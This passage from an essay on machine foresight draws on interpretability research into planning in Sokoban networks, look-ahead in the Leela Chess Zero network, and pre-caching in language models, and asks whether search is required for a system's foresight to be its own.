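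A missile that looked up its meeting point in a table calculated by its engineers would be a harder case. It would represent a future position and steer by it, so it would have foresight by the definition used here, but the engineers would have made the prediction. A trained network could fall between these cases. It might recall that a certain pattern of chess pieces usually ends in mate on a certain square, or work out the mate from how the pieces move. Testing it on patterns unlike those in its training would help show which it does.

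Another forum post, *Optimisation*, sorts systems by prediction instead of search. It distinguishes behaviour that was selected because it achieves an outcome, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics, from behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve the outcome, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure computer. The missile with the formula belongs in the second group. However, a footnote adds that the predictions may come from whoever made the system. A bottle cap would then count as predictive because its designer foresaw spilled water, so this version of the distinction doesn't separate a system's own foresight from its designer's.

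One reader of that post asks whether prediction might be a kind of selection, in which a system considers several hypotheses and keeps those that fit best. It can be, but the missile's formula doesn't work that way. Another commenter gives what seems a better answer, that a predictive system needs beliefs about the outside world and may also contain search.

### What counts as an explicit objective

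Hubinger and colleagues require the objective to be "explicitly represented" within the system, but it is unclear what counts as explicit. In the attention layer that turned the pairs into 6, no activation held the loss. None held the weight 2 either, because the layer multiplied everything out in one calculation. If an explicit objective has to be a score that the system stores and reads, this layer doesn't have one. But the requirement can't be that strict, because Hubinger and colleagues treat gradient descent as a standard example of an optimizer, and it can run on gradients alone, without calculating the loss.

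Having an explicit target isn't enough for search, since an ordinary thermostat stores the temperature it is set to and doesn't search for anything. A more reasonable requirement is that some part of the system determines which options count as better, so that changing this part would change the choice in a predictable way. Von Oswald and colleagues designed an attention layer that has such a part. Their "mesa-layer" finds the weight that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and a single number, 1/λ, sets the strength of the penalty. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the solution is

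w = 10 / (5 + 1/λ)

With almost no penalty, w is about 2 and the prediction for an input of 3 is about 6. Raising 1/λ to 5 lowers w to 1 and the prediction to 3.

This layer causes a problem for the search view. It has an objective that researchers can find and adjust, but it calculates the best weight with a formula, without trying any others. If solving a formula counts as search, then the missile searches too, because its formula gives the course that minimizes the miss distance. The search view could then credit the missile with foresight, but only by giving up the idea that search involves comparing options. If solving a formula doesn't count, a layer is an optimizer if it takes a gradient step towards the best weight, but not if it calculates the same weight directly. That difference seems irrelevant to whether a system's foresight is its own.

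It is also unclear whether a system is searching if it develops one good plan and never considers another, as some networks that play Sokoban might. In the knight puzzle, suppose a network starts its plan with the sacrifice, adds the pawn's capture and then the rook's mate, and plays the knight move. Whether this is search depends on what the network would have done if the plan had failed. If it would have dropped the plan and tried another, it was searching and succeeded on its first attempt. If it would have altered the plan to improve the plan's score, that also seems to count as search, since gradient descent likewise improves one set of parameters without keeping alternatives. But if it would have played the knight move wherever the plan led, it wasn't selecting anything, and the mate it represented wasn't guiding its choice.

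In an intermediate case, the network might develop a plan only for the knight move and rate that move higher if the plan ends in mate than if it doesn't. This would be foresight, because the represented mate would guide the choice. Rating every legal move and choosing the highest-rated one doesn't seem to be enough to make it search, since an image classifier rates every label in the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers generally aren't optimizers.

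### Whether the exceptions are too unusual to matter

The best defense of the search view is that search and foresight occur separately only in unusual cases. Lookup tables work for tic-tac-toe but not for anything complicated, and formulas work for targets that fly in straight lines. In a world with many branching possibilities, a system has to search through them to reliably act well for the sake of later results. Search would then be a good practical sign of foresight, even if exceptions are conceivable.

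Block's machine, which holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a table, would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different sequences, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer for his argument, but it doesn't help explain how an actual network works.

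Block also suggests that a smaller machine, with fewer stored conversations and a set of tricks, might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. Trained networks make this compromise much more plausible, because an amortized policy can use the same parameters for similar situations and so needs far less storage than a complete table. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes almost all of contemporary machine learning as amortized. Skilful behaviour without search is therefore common in the systems whose foresight is in question, even if it would be strange in a person.

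Search without foresight may also be common. Choosing the best of several finished answers is a simple procedure, and if von Oswald and colleagues are even partly right about language models, these models fit a rule to past examples whenever they learn from a prompt. Defenders of the search view can exclude such cases by counting only searches over predicted outcomes. But the missile also predicts an outcome and acts on it, and this restriction gives no reason to deny that the missile has foresight.

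The reply is strongest where an opponent or a changing environment can upset a plan. In the knight puzzle, Black has only one legal move after the sacrifice, so following a single line is enough. If Black could also move the king, a network that considered only the pawn's capture might give up its knight for nothing. Considering both moves would make its foresight more reliable. But a network that considered only the capture would still have chosen the sacrifice because of a mate it represented, so it would have lacked only a second prediction.

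## How Sokoban-playing networks build plans at run time

A trained network might respond to a position as the tic-tac-toe table does, with an answer already fixed by training, or it might work out a new answer, as the missile calculates its meeting point. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from networks that play Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and floor and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. A mistake may show up only much later. For example, the first box might go onto the nearest target and then block the way to the others. It therefore helps to plan where the boxes will go before pushing any of them.

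In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 board. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost a little for every step. They gave it no model of the game and no program for trying out moves. The version that most later work examines has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through the layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next.

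This network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in component for simulating moves. Memorizing particular levels can't explain much of this, because when Guez and colleagues trained the network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was just 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They distinguished explicit look-ahead, a mechanism, from foresight, the effect it produces, and asked how to describe a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. But behaviour can't show whether this network uses a representation of the future to choose its moves.

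### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction, and another to predict whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side.

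Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, so it had little chance of computing a route itself. These probes did far better than similar ones given the raw board, and their predictions, combined across the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To find out whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, and changed the activations g at chosen squares:

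g′ = g + w_k

Here w_k is the list of weights that the probe uses to detect outcome k, such as "right" or "never". The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

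| Layer edited | Player takes longer walk | Same, random weights | Box takes longer route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between sets of random weights, but the gap is still large. The edits also marked only the first step of the longer route, and the network filled in the rest, which it wouldn't have done if it just turned each edit into a single move.

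The researchers had designed these simple levels for the test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels, with a more precise editing method. Their edits redirected a box as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failed edits would have led to an obvious dead end. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. If they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

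### More time before the first push

If the network builds its plan gradually, extra computation should improve the plan even when the board stays the same. Guez and colleagues tested this by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report a 4.7% gain from six such steps and a slight decline beyond 16.

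Bush and colleagues used probes to track the network's plan during this time. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, and the routes the probes read came steadily closer to what the agent later did. In one example, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor where it would have cut the player off from another box. A few passes later, the network had replaced that route with a longer one that worked.

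The extra time seems to help most when the push that looks best at first is wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues picked out the levels that the network solved only with six extra steps. Without those steps, the network put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

### How a path forms

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains much of how the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained arrives at a route. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The paper identifies 59 of them as "path channels", which hold the plan. Twenty of these are for pushing boxes, and each covers one direction. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

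Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing this information from only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

On a small example board, the target is three squares below a box and three to its right. Walls fill the 2 × 2 block between them, and the floor around the outside is open so that the player can get behind the box. The box has two shortest routes to the target, down and then right or right and then down.

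The network starts its plan from both the box and the target. It applies kernels, which are small grids of weights, to the image of the board, using the same weights at every square. Some kernels respond to the box and activate the "down" and "right" channels at and near its square. Others respond to the target and activate channels at the squares from which one last push could move the box onto it.

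Other kernels then extend these fragments a square or so at a time. A forward kernel passes "down" activation to the square below, and a backward kernel passes it to the square above, so one path grows away from the box while another grows back from the target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the path from running through them. On this board, the fragments meet at the lower left and upper right corners, which completes both routes.

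The box can take only one of the two routes. At its square, the "down" and "right" channels each strengthen themselves and weaken the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and that each new value is 1.5 times the channel's own value minus half the other's. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, and after four rounds "right" is below zero. The real network has a slight bias towards "down", which breaks the tie on a similar board in the paper. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

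Other channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square, to show where the player must walk. The network then picks out the step at the player's current square and makes that move. After the move, the new image of the board erases the completed step from the plan.

Now suppose another wall halfway along the bottom row blocks the path that goes down and then right. The wall puts a negative value in the "right" channel there. The kernels that extend a path also pass on negative values, so this one travels back around the corner and up towards the box. "Down" weakens at the box's square, and the network switches to the route that starts by going right.

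*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* documents this kind of retreat on a 20 × 20 board. A path growing back from the target took the wrong branch at a junction and hit a wall. A negative value at the wall spread back to the junction, the other branch grew, and the route reached the box. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that went straight through the wall. They made the same change at many moments when part of a plan was about to disappear, drawn from 512 levels. The change preserved that part 85.1% of the time in the channels for later pushes, but only 48.9% of the time in the channels for imminent pushes, where other mechanisms also remove steps.

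### Boards unlike those in training

The same rules work on some boards that did not appear in training. Bush and colleagues found that their network connected boxes to targets on boards with five or six of each. It also did so on boards with no player, although on some of these the plan later vanished for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The routes on these boards were look-ahead, but there was no player whose moves they could guide. These routes suggest that the procedure needs only boxes and targets to start.

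The network performs worse on larger boards. Its final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a simple readout of the next move. On a public collection of levels, this version solved 64 of the 484 that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions. It solved only 221 of the 486 that fitted within the original size, so its failures were due to difficulty as well as size.

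A simpler test isolates the effect of distance by using boards with one long zig-zag corridor. The network solved these boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however much extra time it had. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces such failures to activations that fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag boards up to 25 × 25, but larger factors could make it unstable. At 1.4, its plan for one 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop, although the paper's main text reports that the same factor solved a board of this size.

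This failure suggests that the network follows a procedure for extending paths rather than looking up stored responses. Making its weights 20% stronger could repair a procedure that extends paths correctly but too weakly, whereas it would be unlikely to supply missing responses.

Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason, and the researchers couldn't determine how the network chooses when to switch between boxes. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks of this design that they trained separately, but a network with a different design might learn to play in another way.

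### The procedure and the plan

Training sets the network's kernels, which stay the same on every board. They encode rules such as "continue in this direction", "turn if you can't" and "give up a path that hits a wall". The network uses these rules to work out a route for each board. The route exists only in the network's activations, and it changes if someone moves a wall.

The network has foresight, even though simple rules produce it. Each step is a fixed response, and passing activation to the next square through a kernel involves no more thought than a plover's rule for reacting to a cue. But the first push down depends on a target six pushes away, by way of the pushes in between. The network also represents those intermediate pushes, and changing that representation changes the first push.

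### Whether the network compares plans

It is less clear whether this planning is also search, and two papers about the same trained network disagree. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They saw it replace one plan with another but found no sign that it held several at once, and their probes found no values attached to the plans.

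*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports both. On the board with two equally short routes, both routes are active until one suppresses the other. The paper also argues that the activations resemble a value function, an estimate of how good each action is. Targets raise the value of the pushes that lead to them, walls lower it, and the stronger direction wins. On this basis, the paper claims to have settled that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. It excludes von Oswald and colleagues' transformers because fitting a rule to a prompt isn't agentic behaviour.

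The learned value also differs from the training reward. Training penalised the network for every step, but the path activations don't represent a route's length. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network took the longer one. When they left a gap of three squares in the longer route and two in the shorter, it took the shorter one. It seems to take whichever route connects first and most strongly, which is usually the shortest because short routes take fewer passes to draw.

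This is a difference between what training rewarded and what the network selects by, like the one between doors and red things, though here it is harmless. It also makes the comparison of routes look more like a race than an evaluation. No part of the network is known to score one finished route against another. Fragments of routes compete where they conflict, and the same activation represents both a step in the plan and that step's score.

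The network probably counts as an optimizer if that only requires a part that determines which options do better. Removing the connections between directions stops it from choosing, and giving one route a head start changes which route it chooses. The evidence is weaker if an optimizer must predict the outcome of each plan and then compare them. On the search view, whether the network has its own foresight would depend on which definition is right. That seems odd, because on a board with only one route the network would draw a path and follow it in much the same way, with nothing to compare.

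### Reasons from training and reasons in the plan

The network learned from the results of its own moves, so it meets Butlin's condition for agency. It also seems to fit Dretske's view. Its "right" channels presumably came to control pushes because doing so led to reward, which would give them the kind of function Dretske describes. But no reward ever reinforced this route on this board. The history of learning can explain what activation in a "right" channel means, but where it appears depends on the arrangement of boxes and walls.

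That partly answers Ludwig's complaint that learned links are too rigid to explain action. The same activation can lead to a push now, a push 30 steps later or no push at all, depending on the rest of the plan. Because the experiments alter the network's routes but not the value of its targets, they leave open whether it would pass a devaluation test, which would require it to change its plan if a target lost its value.

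On Dennett's view, the network can represent that a push leads towards a target, which is the reason for making it, without representing why extending paths from both ends is efficient.

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this pacing gives the network time to plan. Its plans were less accurate than usual when pacing began, and they improved faster than usual while it lasted. Making the agent stand still for six steps before it moved eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced much of their pacing with standing still.

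The researchers call most of this pacing deliberate. Their results show that it serves a purpose and that training encouraged it, but the network needn't represent that purpose. A tendency to pace whenever the path activations are weak or changing quickly would produce the same behaviour. The agent may therefore push a box because of where the box will end up, but pace without representing the reason for pacing.

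## Where the look-ahead lies in chess networks

The Sokoban network learned only from the rewards its own moves earned, and nothing else looked ahead for it during training, so any foresight in that system has to be in the network. Leela Chess Zero is harder to judge because look-ahead can occur in three places. A search program tries out continuations to produce the training data, the policy network may look ahead in the single pass that rates the legal moves, and a search program runs again when the full engine plays a game. The three can favour different moves, and then it isn't obvious where the foresight is or whether it decides what Leela plays.

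### Search in training and in play

Leela's network has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head gives probabilities for winning, drawing and losing. The search program uses both, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes. It starts from the current position and works down a tree of continuations, at each position following the move with the highest

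Q + c P √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the probability the policy head gives the move, N is the number of times the program has tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves in that position. Q is the average result of the continuations tried so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and c controls how much P counts. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that evaluation to update Q for every move that led there.

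Suppose the program has tried a safe move 15 times and a sacrifice once. The safe move has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.1, the sacrifice has P = 0.15 and Q = 0.5, and c is 2. The safe move scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.4, and the sacrifice scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.15 × 4/2 = 1.1. The program therefore tries the sacrifice next, although the policy head rated it much lower than the safe move. It will keep returning to the sacrifice while the results stay good.

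The program produces training data by playing whole games against itself. The policy head learns to match the share of search visits that each move received, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. An earlier model guided these searches for the network in the knight puzzle. When the engine plays a real game, it runs much the same search within a limited budget and plays the move with the most visits.

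Unlike evolution, Leela's training program examined positions that had not yet occurred and favoured moves because of them. One could therefore credit the training search with some of the network's apparent foresight, as Block credits his machine's programmers with its puns. But Block's programmers had thought of every conversation, whereas the training search never examined most of the positions the network will meet. The search can have contributed only something general to the network's play in those positions, such as a habit or a method.

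### A prediction about chess

Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that, under reasonable limits on computation, a plain reinforcement-learning network such as DQN would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. They pointed out that the best chess and Go programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

They also suggested that building search into a system could reduce the network's need to learn its own. In play, Leela's search program can look ahead for the network. But in training, the network has to predict the result of a search in a single pass, so any look-ahead it can do by itself should help.

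Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without an external search. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

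The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain that score. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation into the network.

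This neither confirms nor contradicts the prediction, which was about search inside a network, because a network that plays without an external search may still search internally. This network also learned differently from DQN. It was trained on answers Stockfish had already found by searching, so training could do far more of the work of choosing moves in advance than if the network had learned from its own games. A network can also approximate the results of a search without following its steps, perhaps by combining thousands of patterns.

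Comparing playing strengths doesn't show where the look-ahead lies either. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, their network rated 2299 and Leela's policy network 2292, but Leela's solved only 88.6% of the puzzles, so networks of nearly equal strength can evidently have different abilities. With a search of 400 simulations, Leela rose to 2858 and solved 99.6%, so whatever its network does in one pass doesn't replace the external search. Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in training and input make comparisons between engines unreliable.

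### Future moves in a single pass

Jenner and colleagues were the first to report look-ahead inside Leela's policy network. In each of its 15 layers, the network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The final score for a move depends only on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about *future* moves on the squares involved, so they would expect h4 to matter in the knight puzzle.

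The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for example by adding or removing a pawn, that changed the larger network's output but hardly affected the smaller one's. Comparing the two networks helped filter out changes that simple heuristics would pick up. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

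In the early layers, patching mattered most on the altered square. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land (h4 in the knight puzzle) became important, and in the late layers the first move's landing square (g6) did. At layer 10, patching the third move's square reduced the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining squares reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

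Information about the third move must reach the first move's square to affect the choice. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, that often carries it there. The head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. Deleting only the connection from the third move's square to the first's reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, far more than deleting all the others together.

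Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. The network has 29 heads whose connections follow the way rooks move, and similar sets for knights and bishops. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues blocked that information but left the connection for the move itself intact. On puzzles that continue past the third move, this kind of ablation reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is better evidence for look-ahead than the importance of one square, because it suggests that the network also uses the move's consequences.

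The evidence for look-ahead comes from unusually difficult positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues couldn't explain why the squares of the opponent's reply seemed less important, or fully describe the algorithm.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth). The seventh appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. How much the squares involved in these later moves matter depends heavily on the set of puzzles, and some attention heads behave differently when checkmate is near. The network may therefore use several specialized mechanisms rather than one procedure that looks equally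 far ahead in every position.

Cruz also reports evidence that the network can represent more than one future branch. This is relevant to the view that the network searches, but it could represent two branches without comparing them. A stronger test would make one branch look worse and check whether the network's output shifts toward the other as a result.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

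These studies mostly concern puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles in which the network seems to find the answer and then plays something else. To see which moves the network favors partway through its computation, the researchers switched off the contributions of all later layers and sent the activations to the policy head. Playing the moves read from the middle layers gives a rating of roughly 1000, compared with 1670 for the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the complete network.

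The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the network's final output. They found 8,648 such puzzles using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which excludes puzzles that the network couldn't continue correctly.

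Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. The middle layers may not have actually solved these puzzles, because the same study found that early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, and more than three quarters of the right moves are checks. A layer that merely favoured checks would get some of the puzzles right by accident.

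The researchers therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead. In 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, the effect of the third move's square exceeded a stringent threshold based on randomly chosen squares. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one position with a mate in two, the network gave the right move a probability of 5.8%, and deleting the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had found lowered it to 1.0%. So the look-ahead still affected the output, even though it didn't determine the top move.

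Showing that look-ahead produced the earlier solution is harder. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Deleting that connection knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they deleted all the other connections in the same head. Deleting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes, but many of the earlier solutions could still have come from aggressive heuristics.

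The value head's estimates are another reason for caution. On forgotten puzzles, it puts the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. After the right move, its estimate rises to 75.6%. If the network had already found the win, we might expect a higher estimate before the move.

But the value head is trained on the results of actual play, so a winning move raises its estimate only to the extent that the network is likely to play it. The network gives the right move an average probability of 16.9% on these puzzles. If it wins about 75.7% of the time after playing that move, the move contributes 0.169 × 0.757, or about 12.8 percentage points, to its chance of winning. Adding the other moves gives about 23%, close to the value head's estimate. The low estimate is therefore compatible with look-ahead elsewhere in the network, although it also shows that the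 solution isn't available to every part of the network.

### What the training search would have chosen

Leela's policy head learns to match search results, so the network might have learned to miss sacrifices from searches that missed them too. To check, the researchers ran the original training search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

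These positions probably never occurred in training. If they had, the training target would have favoured the solution, and the updates would have pushed the network towards it. The second-last layer was closer to the target than the final layer in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, as measured by the network's training loss.

The final layer still helps overall, adding about 600 rating points in whole games. The researchers selected these puzzles because the final output gets them wrong, and on solved puzzles the second-last layer was closer in only 7.3% of cases. Training may have produced an adjustment that helps in most positions but is wrong in some rare ones.

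### Steering away from safe play

The researchers suspected that this adjustment favours safety. To measure it, they borrowed formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and the opponent's threats. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Suppose a quiet move improves the player's safety from enemy threats by 20 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 30. If the layer gives the quiet move a probability of 0.4 and the sacrifice 0.6, its preference is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Across real positions, the late layers shifted toward safer moves.

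They then calculated the change in activations that would most increase this focus on enemy threats, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games. Shifting the second-last layer's activations in the opposite direction, by half their typical size, made the network choose the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the size of the shift on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it fixed 519 and spoiled 129, and shifts in random directions had much less effect.

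The same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that separate set that no layer had solved, so it does more than release answers the network had already reached. It also makes aggressive moves more attractive, and most of the forgotten puzzles reward aggression. But three of the four safety measures steered the network better than simply favouring captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. With steering at an early layer instead, about three quarters of the improvement still appeared only in the final layer, which supports the idea that the push weakens a late adjustment.

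This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the wrong moves, but it doesn't show how the preference works or that the preference alone overrides the look-ahead. Stockfish's formulas also may not match the features the network uses. Other Leela networks also lose solutions between the middle and final layers, but the researchers traced the causes in only one network.

### How search during play corrects the network

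The full engine can recover a move that its policy network rejected. The researchers measured how often the engine played the right first move with different search budgets. They also tried a version whose policy came from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, second-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
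| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a budget of one, the engine plays the policy network's top move. With a larger budget, it tries the sacrifice, and the value head usually rates the resulting position as winning. This raises the move's Q and leads the search to visit it more often. The final layer's low probability for the move slows this process but rarely prevents it. On solved puzzles, the normal policy does better at small budgets.

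The foresight behind the engine's success should be credited to the search program and the network together, not to the network's single pass. The program had to play the sacrifice on a simulated board and run the network again, and it needed the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

### Whose foresight, and whose move

A network can therefore contain look-ahead that points to the right move, as the training search would have, and still play a different one. The search view is easy to apply to the complete engine, which compares continuations and chooses by their results, but harder to apply to the network alone. Even if future work shows that the middle layers compare lines of play, their ranking isn't the one that determines the move.

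A defender could say that the network looked ahead and then failed to act on what it found, as a person might plan a sacrifice and then not play it. That seems reasonable, but it gives up part of the view's appeal, which was that a system's own search explains its choices. The defender also cannot explain the quiet move by the foresight of the training search, because that search would have chosen the sacrifice.

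Dennett's view explains the quiet move more easily. A habit of avoiding risk may work well in ordinary games, which gives it a free-floating rationale. That rationale competes with a reason that the network does represent. Dennett needn't find this strange, since people also reject ideas because they dislike the feel of them. But it makes the intentional stance less reliable, because someone who saw only the quiet move would conclude that the network had missed the mate.

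Dretske could say that the activations on h4 acquired their function in positions where they helped produce the right answer, and keep it even when something else determines the move. Beliefs don't always determine what people do either. But Dretske wants an inner state's meaning to explain behaviour. In the position with a mate in two, the look-ahead helps explain why the right move has a probability of 5.8% rather than 1.0%, but it doesn't explain the move the network ranks first.

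If foresight requires a represented future to guide what a system does, then whether the network has foresight depends partly on how the program uses its output. The difference between 5.8% and 1.0% wouldn't affect a program that always plays the top-rated move. A program that samples moves according to their probabilities would play the right one almost six times as often because of the look-ahead. In the full engine, a higher probability leads the search to try the move sooner, so look-ahead can still help decide the game even when the network rates another move higher.

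## Whether language models plan for words they have yet to write

A chess network rates the moves in one position and then stops. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An early word can therefore affect which later words fit. If a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", then "accountant" fits as the next word but "bookkeeper" does not. The model may have represented "accountant" before it wrote "an", or training may simply have made "an" likely after text like this.

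Researchers can often read information about later words from a model's activations. That is look-ahead, but the information might be there only by accident, and it might not affect the words the model writes before them.

### Computing something now for later use

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations for why a model's internal states contain information about later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but may help with a later one. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful for later ones too.

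Training can reward both, because a transformer's computation at one token can read the activations from earlier tokens. Let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction at position j, and let θ_i be the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The parameters are the same at every position, but treating them as separate copies shows where each part of the gradient comes from:

∇_θ ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

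The terms with j = i reward computing whatever helps the prediction at position i, which may leave breadcrumbs. The terms with j > i encourage pre-caching, because they reward computing something at position i that lowers the loss at later positions. During training, an error in predicting the last word of a line can therefore change what the model computes at the start of the line. The training process needs no foresight to do this, since the whole line is already in the training text.

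To find out how much the later terms matter, Wu and colleagues trained some models without them, a method they call myopic training. They began with an artificial task in which the model receives a random number x at each position and usually has to return it. With probability p, it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives doesn't help with the current answer but makes a later sum much easier.

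When p is 0.01, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no later answer will use a given sine. Ordinary training still produced a model that computed the sines in advance. Its error, adjusted for how rarely the sum comes up, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

So this model prepares for later positions, but it needn't represent anything that will happen at them. It computes the sine whether or not a sum is coming. It does so because the sine might be needed later, but this can be what Dennett calls a free-floating rationale, a reason the model itself doesn't represent.

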